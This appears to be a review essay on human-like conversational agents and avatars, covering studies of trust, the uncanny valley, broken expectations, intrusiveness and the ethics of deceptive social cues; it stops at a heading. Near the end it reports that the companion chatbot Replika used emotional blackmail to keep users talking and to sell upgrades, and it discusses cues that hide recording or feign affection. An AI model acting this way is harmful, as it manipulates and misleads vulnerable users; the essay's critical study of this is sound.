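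People may also use systems they do not trust. Ouyang and colleagues cite a survey in China in which 61.7% of people with healthcare needs were willing to try diagnosis and treatment services that involved AI, but only 43.5% trusted the diagnostic results. So at least 18% of respondents were willing to try a service without saying they trusted its results. Some may have been willing because the alternative was a long wait for a doctor.

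### After the first session

Most of these studies lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people will keep using an agent. First impressions may be too favourable because the experience is new. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people chatted seven times in three weeks with Mitsuku, a text chatbot, and their ratings of the relationship fell over time.

Users' liking for an agent does not always fade so quickly. After a month, people who used the friendlier version of the FitTrack exercise adviser still liked it more than users of the plain version liked theirs. FitTrack had a purpose and a daily routine, whereas Mitsuku offered only conversation. That may explain the different results, but so could many other differences between the two studies.

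A more human-like format may not help in the long run. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared a text chatbot with two kinds of voice. The format had no significant effect on people's loneliness or on how much they socialised with others. Albrecht and colleagues describe what seems to be the same trial and add that voice initially had some advantages over text, but these weakened with prolonged use.

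Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tested their participants again about two months after the first conversation. Only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who had had no conversation, by about 0.66 out of four. The result is promising but uncertain, because half of the participants did not return, some of those who did had talked to their agent again in the meantime, and the whale was not significantly better than all the other figures. The researchers tested whether a conversation had a lasting influence, but not whether people would choose to keep talking to a whale.

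### Tasks and users that suit a face

Research cited by Robb and colleagues suggests that embodiment can help with tutoring and other tasks that need constant engagement, but may not help when people consult an agent only now and then. In the fire simulation, one participant said the robot's face made it easier to tell whether it was listening or processing, while others found the face distracting or eerie.

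Text may be better for a short, routine task. *Embodied Conversational Agents: Research Prospects for Social Psychology and an Exemplary Study* (2009) tested a security system that identified people by their physical characteristics. The system gave instructions through text, a voice or an embodied agent, and either let people in at once or wrongly rejected them twice. People rated the text version best overall, but when the system rejected them, the voice and the agent had more favourable effects than text. Users may welcome a social cue more when something has gone wrong, though a face may not be necessary, since the voice helped too.

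Text also has an advantage when the information is complicated. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared a text chat with an avatar that explained privacy policies in virtual reality. The avatar engaged people more, but many preferred text for complex details because they could reread it and go at their own pace. Some also felt uncomfortable around the avatar.

A less human-like agent may be better for embarrassing subjects. Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots compared better with human staff in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, perhaps because customers think a machine won't judge them. A face could weaken that advantage. In Sproull's experiment, people presented themselves more favourably to a talking face than to text, which suggests they worried more about being judged.

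There is less evidence about which users prefer a face. The Almere model suggests that older people who enjoy an agent's company will want to use it, but it doesn't show that all of them will enjoy a face. Personality may also matter. Extroverts and introverts seemed to trust different versions of REA, but the evidence was weak.

An agent with a face can also show its answers as text. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people tried a medical avatar that spoke its answers and displayed them on screen. Of the features they were asked about, the text contributed most to their trust and the avatar's hospital uniform contributed least. The text may have contributed most because the speech was sometimes hard to hear.

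## Why users reject agents with human-like cues

Convenience explains why some people prefer text, but others dislike the agent itself. There are four main explanations for why users reject an agent with human-like cues:

- **Eeriness.** The agent is almost like a person, and this unsettles the user.
- **Broken expectations.** A human-like agent seems to promise human ability, so its failures disappoint more.
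- **Intrusion and cost.** The agent interrupts, watches the user, or takes up time and attention.
- **Objection to the source.** The user wants help or sympathy from a person, however good the machine's version is.

These explanations lead to different predictions. An eerie agent should put users off even when it does its job well, whereas broken expectations should matter only when the agent fails. An intrusive agent should annoy people even if it looks nothing like a human. Users who object to dealing with a machine should reject even a flawless agent once they know it is one.

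### The uncanny valley

In a 1970 essay (in authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley*, 2012), the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for robots as the robots become more human-like, but only up to a point. In his account, affinity drops sharply when a robot looks almost human, can turn into revulsion, and recovers only when the likeness is complete. This drop is the valley on a graph of affinity against human likeness.

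Mori put an industrial robot near the start of the curve and a toy robot halfway up the first hill. Near the bottom of the valley he put a realistic artificial hand, which looks real until someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. He thought that movement would exaggerate the whole curve, making likeable figures more likeable and eerie ones eerier. His example was a robot with 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka. When its smile unfolded at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy. (Slowing a smile does not always have this effect, since people trusted the slower of Krumhuber's two smiles more.)

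Mori advised designers to aim for a moderately human-like design, at the top of the first hill, rather than risk the uncanny valley. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, explains that Mori did not think androids could ever become indistinguishable from people. Agents such as Tavus's Griffin are now getting close to that on a screen.

Mori's essay offered examples and a conjecture, but no experiment. Some later experiments have found the uncanny valley. Lischetzke and colleagues, in *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley*, confirmed it in two experiments, with 226 and 336 people, using morphed images, which blend one picture gradually into another. But blending can create flaws, such as blurred or doubled edges, that make the middle images look odd regardless of how human they look. Grundke et al. (2024) note that researchers still disagree about whether Mori's curve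 fits the evidence.

In *Agent vs. Avatar*, Thaler, Schlögl and Groth (2020) tested embodied conversational agents by showing 215 people eight-second videos of six figures. Four were agents from a European research project, and the other two, Sophie and Michael, had slightly more realistic faces that copied a real person's expressions. Viewers rated each figure on seven-point scales.

| Figure | Humanness | Eeriness | Attractiveness |
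|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.58 | 3.19 | 3.43 |
| Lena | 2.63 | 3.14 | 4.61 |
| Christian | 2.63 | 3.15 | 3.96 |
| Alice | 3.15 | 3.32 | 4.16 |
| Sophie | 3.41 | 3.46 | 4.40 |
| Michael | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.07 |

Eeriness rose with humanness (*r* = 0.57), but all six figures scored below the midpoint of 4 for humanness, so they cover only a short part of Mori's curve. The correlation isn't evidence of an uncanny valley, because the study didn't test whether more convincing figures would be more or less eerie.

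The eeriness scale also measured more than discomfort. It ran from "dull" to "freaky", from "boring" to "shocking" and from "predictable" to "thrilling", so a lively figure could score higher than a bland one without disturbing anyone. Thaler and colleagues conclude that people's affinity for an agent falls as realism rises, but the attractiveness ratings don't follow that pattern, since Sophie was both the second eeriest figure and the second most attractive.

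### Features that don't match

Mori did not explain in detail why an almost-human figure should be eerie, but he guessed that the feeling protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. Most later explanations concern the figure's physical features. On the perceptual account, features that differ in realism disturb people. Wang et al. give the example of human-like eyes combined with a doll-like nose. If this account is right, a figure whose features are all equally artificial should not disturb people.

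A review by Kätsyri and colleagues, in Cheetham's edited collection *The Uncanny Valley Hypothesis and Beyond* (2018), supports the idea that mismatched features are one cause of eeriness. In a 2016 experiment cited by Du and colleagues, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay found that figures seemed eerier when their features were less consistent in realism, but not when it was harder to tell what kind of thing they were. This counts against the rival idea that people feel uneasy because they can't decide whether a figure is human.

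The perceptual account also explains why cartoon characters usually don't unsettle people. *Uncanny or Not?* (2025) describes a study in which Schwind and colleagues had 108 people judge 75 virtual characters. They concluded that highly stylised characters can often avoid the effect, while realistic ones can still be eerie if they move unnaturally. *The Uncanny Valley in medical simulation-based training* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. Realism makes people less tolerant of flaws, but it does not cause the unease by itself.

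### Machines that seem to feel

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed instead that a human-like face unsettles people because it suggests that the machine has feelings. They distinguish between agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People accept that machines can have some agency but expect them to have no experience.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 120 people watched a 12-second video of the robot Kaspar, filmed either from the front, showing its face, or from behind, showing only its wiring. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale). The difference is medium to large (*d* of about 0.65), although most people who saw the face felt only slightly uneasy. They also thought the robot more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more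 capable of planning.

In the second experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer and saw no face. The average unease rating was 3.27 among those who read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, 1.36 among those who read that it could plan and control itself, and 1.22 among those who read only that it was powerful. The perceptual account can't explain this difference, because there were no facial features to mismatch. In the third experiment, people were more unnerved by a man who could not feel anything than by an ordinary man or one who could not make plans.

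But the supercomputer was only a description, and people may react differently to a claim that a machine feels hunger than to an agent that smiles at them. People might also worry about what a computer that feels fear would do, or that switching it off would be cruel. Gray and Wegner accept that perceived feelings are not the only cause of the uncanny valley effect. They cite evidence that monkeys also show the effect, which suggests that it does not always depend on ideas about minds.

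In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had 92 people watch two characters in virtual reality have an emotional, empathic conversation. Everyone saw the same recorded scene, but some believed that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did. The researchers also varied whether the characters seemed to follow a script or act on their own. People found the scene significantly eerier when they thought the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences expressing their own empathy.

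The faces and movements were identical, so mismatched features cannot explain the difference. Ratings of how human-like and attractive the characters were did not differ significantly either. However, the participants only watched a conversation, and users might react differently to an agent that comforts them. In Ouyang's study, empathic replies from a medical chatbot increased trust, which would be surprising if signs of feeling mainly put people off.

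Feelings may not be the only part of a mind that people find eerie in a machine. In online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), people read descriptions of new robots. Robots that could feel seemed the eeriest to them, but robots that could plan also seemed eerier than robots that were simply tools. Gray and Wegner had found no significant effect of planning, but their experiment had only about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed one.

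The perceptual account and the account based on apparent feelings can both be true, but they imply different design changes. Designers should make the face more consistent if the problem is mismatched features, but make the agent less emotional if the problem is apparent feelings. In the second case, a more convincing expression of sympathy could make users more likely to reject the agent.

### Broken expectations

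A human-like agent may also put users off by leading them to expect too much. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) tested this with customer-service chatbots in *Blame the Bot*. They predicted that the problem would be worst for angry customers, because angry people are quick to blame others and retaliate.

In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. For some, the story also included a late delivery and a frustrating call to customer service, to make them angry. They then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot that had a portrait and referred to itself as "I". Both followed the same script and ended by promising that a member of staff would get in touch.

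Angry customers gave Jamie, the human-like chatbot, 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. Customers who were not angry rated Jamie slightly higher (3.44 against 3.16), but this difference could be due to chance. In a separate version of the experiment, sad customers clearly preferred the human-like chatbot (2.53 against 1.90), so a bad mood alone doesn't explain why angry customers disliked Jamie.

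Before the chat, 171 people in another experiment rated on a seven-point scale how much they expected the chatbot to do for them. Afterwards, they used the same kind of scale to rate how much they thought it had done.

| | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Expected help | 4.94 | 5.50 |
| Help received, as rated by customers | 4.09 | 3.88 |
| Shortfall | 0.85 | 1.62 |

Giving the agent a name and a portrait nearly doubled the gap between what customers expected and what they got, mostly by raising expectations. The gap was similar for angry and calm customers, but only the angry ones became less willing to buy from the company after dealing with Jamie, the named agent (2.73 against 3.57 out of seven).

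Raised expectations explain two further results better than eeriness does. When the chatbot solved the problem, angry customers rated the company about equally whether or not the chatbot was human-like, although an eerie portrait should have bothered them even then. When Jamie, the human-like chatbot, told customers that it was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes too high, they expected no more from it than from the plain chatbot, and its disadvantage disappeared.

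Crolic and colleagues also analysed real conversations between a telecommunications company's customers and its chatbot, which had a cartoon portrait, a name and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers rated 34,639 of the conversations. Among angry customers, those who used the chatbot's name more often were less satisfied. Crolic and colleagues took use of the name as a sign that a customer was treating the chatbot as human, but some customers may have used it out of impatience after the chatbot had already failed them.

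The five studies point in the same direction, but several of the main results are only just significant or fall slightly short of significance. In the experiment on purchases, higher expectations explained only a small part of the angry customers' reluctance to buy. None of the chatbots had a moving face, so these studies can't show how much further a face that nods and smiles might raise expectations.

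### Intrusion and cost

Microsoft's Office Assistant is probably the most famous agent that users rejected. It appeared in Office 97, usually as a paper clip with eyes, and offered help based on what the user seemed to be doing. When someone typed the opening of a letter, for example, it might appear and say that they seemed to be writing a letter. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP and dropped it from Office 2007.

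Users probably didn't dislike the cartoon paper clip for its appearance, because it looks too unlike a human to fall into the uncanny valley. A better explanation is that it interrupted people who had not asked for help and took effort to dismiss each time. Users may also have expected an assistant that watched them work to learn what they needed, and been disappointed when it still offered the wrong help. The product's history can't show how much each of these mattered.

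Experiments provide better evidence that help can feel intrusive because the helper is human-like. Kim, Chen and Zhang, as cited by Crolic and colleagues, found that human-like helpers in video games made players enjoy the game less because they felt less in control.

Cues can also distract users. Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, gave an agent a body that people could hear but not see. Twenty-four people sat in a room and had three-minute conversations through headphones with a voice that ran on Google's Gemini model. In some conversations, they also heard the agent walk around, pour water, type and staple papers.

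These sounds made people feel more strongly that the agent was in the room with them. But people also found the agent harder to understand, felt less understood by it and thought it paid less attention to them. They liked it less and ranked it lower. Making the voice seem to come from a particular place in the room also increased the sense of presence, without these overall disadvantages.

The sounds may have made the agent seem distracted, since a person who staples papers while someone is talking probably isn't listening closely. The sounds may also have made the agent's speech harder to follow. Either way, a cue that increases presence can make an agent seem less attentive.

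Being watched is another form of intrusion. To nod at the right moment, an agent has to monitor the user's voice and often their face. In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel found in experiments with 335 and 536 people that robots able to detect thoughts seemed eerier than robots able to detect emotions. By contrast, a robot that has feelings of its own seems eerier than one that can plan. Perhaps people expect others to read their emotions from their faces but expect their thoughts to stay private. Users may therefore accept an agent that reads their expressions more easily than one that seems to know what they are thinking.

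People weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. Grundke concludes in her doctoral dissertation that people seem willing to put up with some aversion to a machine with a human-like mind if it is clearly useful and not fully autonomous. The Office Assistant would have annoyed fewer people if its suggestions had usually been worth the interruption.

### Preferring a human source

Some people may reject an agent because it is not a person, even if they find nothing wrong with what it says. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe studies in which people read empathic responses written by humans and by AI. People rated the AI's responses as more empathic and said those responses made them feel more heard and cared for. But when they could choose between empathy from a human and from AI, they tended to choose the human.

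Wenger calls this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Broken expectations can't easily explain it, because people rated the AI's responses above the human ones, and even above most responses from trained crisis responders. The eeriness of an almost-human face can't explain it either, because people were judging written responses.

One possible reason is that people value the effort behind empathy. The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that empathy matters partly because it takes effort, which shows that the other person cares. But people in the studies thought the AI had put more effort into its responses than the humans had. Perceived effort was more closely linked to perceived empathy for humans than for AI, so people may give a person more credit for trying. What participants meant by a machine's effort is also unclear. Some may have rated how much work a person would have needed to write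 the same response.

Another possible reason is that people want a relationship with someone who has chosen to spend time with them, as a friend who listens has and a model hasn't. The studies don't test this well, because the people offering empathy were strangers. The preference for a human over a model might be stronger if the human were a close friend.

Cameron and Wenger point out that a minority of people did want empathy from AI. They also note that their studies offered a direct choice between a human and a machine, whereas someone upset at three in the morning may have no human to turn to. Users who prefer people may still accept a machine when it is the only option.

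Users seem to value what an agent says less when they know it comes from an agent, but they still value it. Students in Kleinert's study, for example, grew closer to a partner even when it was labelled as an AI.

### Complaints about a current video agent

In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025) compared a photorealistic video avatar with a text chatbot. Eighty adults in Britain filled in a questionnaire about their personality or everyday mental slips, such as forgetting names, and answered follow-up questions from an AI interviewer. Half typed to the chatbot, while the others chose one of six faces for the avatar, made with HeyGen software, and spoke to it. The same language model wrote the questions for both groups.

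People's answers to the avatar averaged 29 words, compared with 14 for the chatbot, although people generally use more words when they speak than when they type. They did not like the avatar more. It scored 3.67 out of five for naturalness and 4.12 for overall experience, while the chatbot scored 3.90 and 4.40. Neither difference was significant, but with 40 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate one.

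Afterwards, participants read a description of the other version and said which they would prefer.

| Version used | Prefer text | Prefer the avatar | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Video avatar | 18 | 13 | 9 |

People who had used the avatar were much more open to it than people who had only read about it. The avatar may have been better than people expected, or people may tend to prefer what they have just used. Among those who had used it, the split of 18 to 13 is too close to show a clear preference for text.

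The participants' comments include examples of all four kinds of objection. One described "weird nodding and movement of the head on a loop", and another said the conversation felt fairly natural as long as they avoided looking at the screen. Both comments suggest eeriness, and the second suggests that the face caused it, since the participant could still hear the voice. Others complained of long pauses or of being interrupted, which broke the impression of talking to a person.

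Some people who preferred text said that speaking made them anxious, or that they wanted to read and answer at their own pace. Their problem was with talking itself, so a more realistic face would not help. One participant was uneasy knowing that they weren't "actually talking to a person" but entering their experience as data. This participant objected to talking to a machine, and perhaps also to being monitored.

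These comments show that the objections exist, but not how common each one is. Many participants also praised the avatar as natural, comfortable and easy to talk to. The avatar differed from the chatbot in voice as well as face, so the ratings can't show the effect of the face alone.

### What better technology can fix

Better rendering should reduce the eeriness that comes from mismatched features. The HeyGen avatar's looped nodding is a technical fault that newer systems could remove by generating movement in response to the user. Krajcovic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found 3D-modelled avatars less human-like than a chatbot, whereas their own video avatar scored about as well as the chatbot for naturalness. That suggests progress, although the two studies differed in many other ways. Progress may also be uneven, because users become less tolerant of the remaining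 flaws as faces become more realistic.

The eeriness of agents that seem to have feelings may not decline. Stein and Ohler's participants reacted to what they believed about the characters, so a more convincing display of empathy could make an agent more unsettling to people who know it is a machine. Familiarity might still reduce the eeriness, which depends on people's expectation that machines do not feel. That expectation could change as children grow up with agents that talk about emotions.

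Better language models should also reduce broken expectations, since Crolic's angry customers did not mind a human-like chatbot that solved their problem. But disappointment depends on the gap between what users expect and what they get:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{expected help} - \text{help received}$$

If a portrait and a name raised expectations by more than half a point, a photorealistic face that nods as the user speaks may raise them further. An agent that discusses a customer's problem fluently but isn't authorized to issue a refund could disappoint people more than a clumsy chatbot they expected little from. The gap between expectations and performance will shrink only if agents' abilities grow faster than the expectations their appearance creates.

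Some intrusions also have partly technical causes. Agents that can better judge when someone has finished speaking will interrupt less, and agents that can better judge when someone needs help will offer it at the wrong time less often. But speaking aloud will still be awkward in a shared office, and listening to a list of figures will still take longer than reading it. Better face reading may also make some users feel more closely watched.

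The objection that the empathy comes from an AI is the least likely to disappear as quality improves, because people in the Penn State studies already thought the AI's responses were better. Those who used AI often were no more willing to choose its empathy, which is evidence against the idea that people only need to get used to it. But the preference for human empathy could still weaken among people who have lived with good agents for ten years, which data on frequent users at one point in time can't rule out.

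### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a man calls a pension provider to close his late wife's account. He reaches a photorealistic video agent that says it is deeply saddened by his loss. It watches him through his camera, pauses before each reply and cannot find the account. He hangs up after two minutes.

All four explanations fit his behaviour, and even he may not know which is right. To find out, the provider could randomly assign similar callers to versions of the agent that each change one thing, then compare how many callers stay on the line.

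| Change to the agent | Explanation that predicts fewer callers will hang up |
|---|---|
| A simple cartoon face replaces the realistic one | Eeriness from mismatched features |
| The agent offers practical help but does not claim to be sad | Eeriness from apparent feelings |
| The agent explains at the start what it can and can't do | Broken expectations |
| Callers can turn off the camera and switch to text | Intrusion and cost |
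| A member of staff speaks the same words through the same face, and callers know this | Objection to the source |

Two of these comparisons could have more than one explanation. A cartoon face might also lower callers' expectations, so the provider should look separately at calls in which the agent finds the account. If the cartoon helps even then, broken expectations are not the reason. Callers might also accept the member of staff's condolences because a person can really feel sad, so the provider should include a version in which the member of staff gives only practical help. If callers still prefer that person to an agent offering the same help, they want to deal with a human being, and changing the agent's face won't satisfy them. They are not merely objecting to a machine that claims to have feelings.

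## When a social cue deceives

The pension provider's agent says that it is deeply saddened by the widower's loss. Even if he finds this comforting and stays on the line, someone could object that the agent has deceived him. The same objection applies to a sympathetic face or an attentive nod. It rests on four premises:

1. The cue signals a state, such as attention or concern.
2. The system does not have that state.
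3. Users believe that it does, or act as if it did.
4. Someone gains from this, or someone comes to harm.

Critics dispute all four, and the answers vary from cue to cue.

### What a cue signals

Some cues reflect a real state of the machine. If an agent nods when its speech recogniser has finished transcribing a phrase, a user can correctly take the nod to mean that her words got through, but she would be wrong to infer that the agent understands how she feels. Because users can interpret the same nod either way, examining the agent alone can't show whether it misleads them. The avatar TANDE's nods were unrelated to what people said, so they would mislead users under either interpretation.

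Critics of sociable robots worry most about cues that suggest feelings. Sherry Turkle argues that "simulated feeling is never feeling", so a robot that looks concerned suggests a mutual relationship that doesn't exist. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher quotes her and disagrees. He points out that people can't look inside each other's minds, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another person's feelings. His partner, for example, can judge whether he loves her only by what he does. Knowing what someone is made of doesn't override that evidence, because we would still take seriously the feelings of a person who behaved normally but turned out to have very little brain tissue. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently acts as if it cares, its user is justified in treating the care as genuine.

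Danaher's ethical behaviourism concerns what users are justified in believing about a robot, and leaves open whether the robot feels anything. On this view, a caring expression is deceptive when it clashes with the rest of the robot's behaviour, not merely because a machine produced it. For example, painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but a user can check whether it can by asking it to describe what she is wearing.

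The argument underrates another kind of evidence, which is knowledge of how the behaviour came about. A concerned face is evidence of concern only if it is more likely when concern is present than when it is absent. If a designer makes the agent look concerned whenever a customer mentions a death, the face appears either way:

$$\frac{P(\text{concerned face} \mid \text{concern})}{P(\text{concerned face} \mid \text{no concern})} = 1$$

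The user then learns nothing about concern from the face, just as an audience learns little about an actor's own grief from the actor's tears. Agents that learn from recordings of people can pick up a rich set of behaviours without the feelings that produced them, so richer behaviour may not separate real concern from apparent concern, as Danaher could reply that it would.

Danaher also describes a defence by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who think that expressive cues exist to help two parties coordinate, and that we should judge them by whether they do. A puzzled look that prompts a user to rephrase her question is a good cue, whatever is happening inside the machine. This defence works well for envelope feedback but less well for condolences, because the widower isn't trying to coordinate anything when the agent claims to be sad.

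### What users believe

Many users know that they are dealing with a machine. The ethicists Sorell and Draper say that a robot deceives only if its design misleads people into thinking it is a real person or animal. Their example is Paro, a furry robot seal that can comfort older people without their mistaking it for a real one. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, think this definition is too narrow. Someone can know that Paro isn't a real seal and still falsely believe that it is fond of them.

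How much users know also depends on who they are. An audience at a robot show may enjoy the illusion as they would a conjuring trick, but a small child may not realise that there is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey cite reports of people with dementia who took ordinary baby dolls for real babies, tried to feed them and gave up their own beds for them.

The third premise also covers users who only act as if the state were there. According to CASA, people do this automatically, while knowing that the agent is a machine. Damiano and Dumouchel treat this as a defence of social cues, since a response that needs no false belief can't depend on deception. This is a reasonable point about the word "deception", but the response can still do harm. A user who knows that an agent feels nothing may still stay ten minutes longer because it looked disappointed. "Manipulation" is a better word for this, and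 reminding the user that the agent is a machine may not help, because there is no false belief to correct.

A human-like interface can also affect people who would rather be alone. Calo (2010) warned in *People Can Be So Fake* that such interfaces could reduce solitude and discourage curiosity, and that encrypting or anonymising data would not prevent this. A user might avoid asking an embarrassing question because a face is looking at her, even if nobody will see what she asked.

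### Whether anyone has to intend it

Sorell and Draper also define deception as intentionally creating false beliefs. Under this definition, a designer who wanted only to make conversation smoother has not deceived users, even if they come to believe something false.

Sharkey and Sharkey look instead at the person who ends up with the false belief. The edible viceroy butterfly fools birds without intending to, because they associate its markings with the inedible monarch. Baby dolls can also deceive people with dementia, though the makers didn't intend this. They conclude that a robot deceives if its appearance and behaviour create the illusion that it is sentient or caring, and that this is wrong if it leads to harm.

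Companies that tune agents on user data can select deceptive cues much as predators selected the butterfly's markings. Suppose a company tries two goodbye expressions on thousands of users and keeps the one that leads to longer conversations. If the sad face wins because lonely users think the agent will miss them, the company has selected for a false belief without anyone intending it. A definition of deception that requires intent would not cover this case.

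Intent still matters for blame. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, hold users responsible for the human-like qualities they perceive in a robot and designers responsible for those they build into it. So a man who decides that his robot vacuum cleaner is shy is solely responsible for that mistake. But a company that learns of such a misunderstanding and keeps the cue because it is profitable shares the responsibility.

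Harm is often the hardest part of a charge of deception to prove. Sharkey and Sharkey describe two ways that deception could cause it. People who think a robot cares about them may tell it secrets, buy what it recommends or neglect their friends, and their relatives may visit less because the robot seems company enough. People who think it understands the world may let it make decisions that it can't make well, which is a form of undeserved reliance. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that the risks to children are largely speculative, because it would be unethical to bring up children with only robots for company. They also accept that some illusions help people, and cite evidence that robot pets can improve vulnerable users' well-being.

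### Three kinds of deception

Danaher's own definition doesn't require a conscious intention. A robot deceives if it gives a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and if this serves some further purpose, whether the robot's or someone else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** is about the outside world. A medical robot might give a patient a false picture of her health to sell her a treatment she doesn't need.
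- **Superficial state deception** is about a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. A robot might look sad without being able to feel sadness.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. A robot might seem not to be watching while it records.

Danaher thinks the rules for human liars also apply to robots that misdescribe the outside world. His behaviourism leads him to deny that robots' displays of feeling are usually deceptive. He is most critical of robots that hide their capacities.

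AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a survey in which almost 500 people judged three imagined robots that deceived someone. Respondents accepted a lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. They usually blamed developers or other third parties for the deceptions they found unacceptable. People might be more forgiving of a robot they had lived with, or feel more hurt by it.

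Privacy researchers have also treated deceptive social cues as a design problem. In *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues proposed five principles for home robots, including honest anthropomorphism. The other four are to collect little data, state what it is for, limit its use, and give people continuing feedback and a say. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Leong and Selinger classified forms of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause.

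Leong and Selinger's argument, as Danaher summarises it, starts from the automatic reactions that CASA describes. Human-like features make people expect human abilities and limits. A robot with two eyes seems to see what a person would see from the same position, but it might also have infrared vision. Users who rely on the face will then fail to protect themselves. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from people.

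Danaher objects that the label "dishonest anthropomorphism" covers both a robot that suggests an ability it lacks and a robot that hides an ability it has. The first may lead a user to waste time holding up a document that the robot can't see, while the second may lead a user to undress in front of a working camera.

### Testing the charge on five cues

An agent could look at the user when its microphone is on and close its eyes when the microphone is off. This gaze shows the microphone's real state, so the second premise is false in this case. It is also a simple example of Calo's suggestion that human-like design might one day replace ineffective privacy policies with a direct notice that people feel. *Eyecam* (2021) presents a webcam shaped like a human eye, with a camera in place of the pupil and moving lids and brows, to make people aware that a device is watching them.

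An agent's gaze is a reliable sign of listening only if its eyes are open whenever the microphone is on and closed whenever it is off. If the eyes close but the microphone stays on to catch a wake word, the agent hides that it can still hear. Even a reliable gaze shows the user only when the system can hear her, not where the sound goes. She may feel that she is confiding in a single listener while her speech is sent to a company's servers.

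Kaminski and colleagues give the example of a robot whose eyes seem to look away while a concealed camera keeps filming. People judge whether they are being watched by where others look, so the cue leads them to drop their guard while they are being filmed. The cue falsely suggests that the system is not watching, so all four premises hold if someone uses the recording.

An on-screen agent's eyes are only a drawing and the camera is somewhere else, so the agent's gaze never changes what the camera can see. A brief glance away at the start of an answer probably doesn't imply anything about the camera, but turning away while the user gets changed implies that the camera can't see them. Well-timed glances away have also led people to disclose more to agents, so a cue meant to make conversation comfortable could make users less careful while the system records them. A separate light that comes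 on with the camera would remove most of the ambiguity.

Danaher calls hidden recording by a companion robot a betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as a sale, with thick ones, such as friendship, which rest on shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a robot that laughs with its user and shares her days can create a thick relation, so spying on her for its maker breaks a duty that an ordinary gadget doesn't have.

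This explains why spying by a companion might feel worse than spying by a doorbell. But as Danaher points out, the explanation applies only to people who accept that a robot's friendship can be genuine. The privacy argument doesn't need that assumption. The user decided what to do in the room based on a false signal, and misleading her this way is wrong whether she considered the robot a friend or an appliance.

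An agent can make a delay more acceptable by showing a "thinking" face, such as a glance away with a "hmm". The face is accurate while the language model is working on the answer, although the processing may have little in common with human thought. It becomes deceptive if the agent shows it when the answer is already available. An engineer can prevent this by linking the face to the processing rather than to a timer.

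Kleinert and colleagues used false delays to help make a partner's answers seem live, when all of them had been written in advance. After five of the eight main questions, students had to wait 3 to 10 seconds, which suggested that someone was still typing. Of the 359 people recruited for the human-labelled part, the researchers excluded only six from the analysis for doubting that the exchange was live. They told everyone the truth afterwards. The waits were only one part of the cover story, so the study can't show how much they contributed. An agent that pauses only to look thoughtful does much less harm than one that pauses to pass for a person, even if the pauses are equally long.

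An agent that looks sad when a user says goodbye suggests a feeling that, on Turkle's view, it doesn't have. Danaher would first ask whether the rest of its behaviour is consistent with that feeling. Suppose the agent looks hurt when a user closes the app, but cheerfully accepts an upgrade that replaces it and never suggests that the user see a friend. It then shows affection only when doing so helps the company, so even a behaviourist has reason to call the affection false.

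Danaher also recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which a man woos a woman through letters that another man writes for him. An exercise coach that looks disappointed when a user skips a session may serve the user's own goal, while a companion that looks disappointed when the user goes to bed probably serves its maker's.

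Text companions already put emotional pressure on users. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites reports that the companion chatbot Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell them upgrades. A face could add to this pressure, as the animated girl's face may have in Takagi and Terada's donation experiment.

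**An avatar that callers take for a person.** Sorell and Draper's strict test rarely applied to the robots of 2017, which seldom fooled anyone for long, but it now applies to Tavus's Griffin, which 48% of callers took for a human after a minute. Ethical behaviourism doesn't justify this deception, because even if the agent's care were genuine, callers would still be wrong to believe they were talking to a person.

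People expect a lifelike face on a video call to belong to a person on the other end, so a company can deceive callers without lying, just by not telling them that they are talking to an agent. A caller who wants to know a shop's opening hours loses little, but someone who describes a family crisis because she thinks another person is listening loses the chance to choose whom she confides in.

### What disclosure changes

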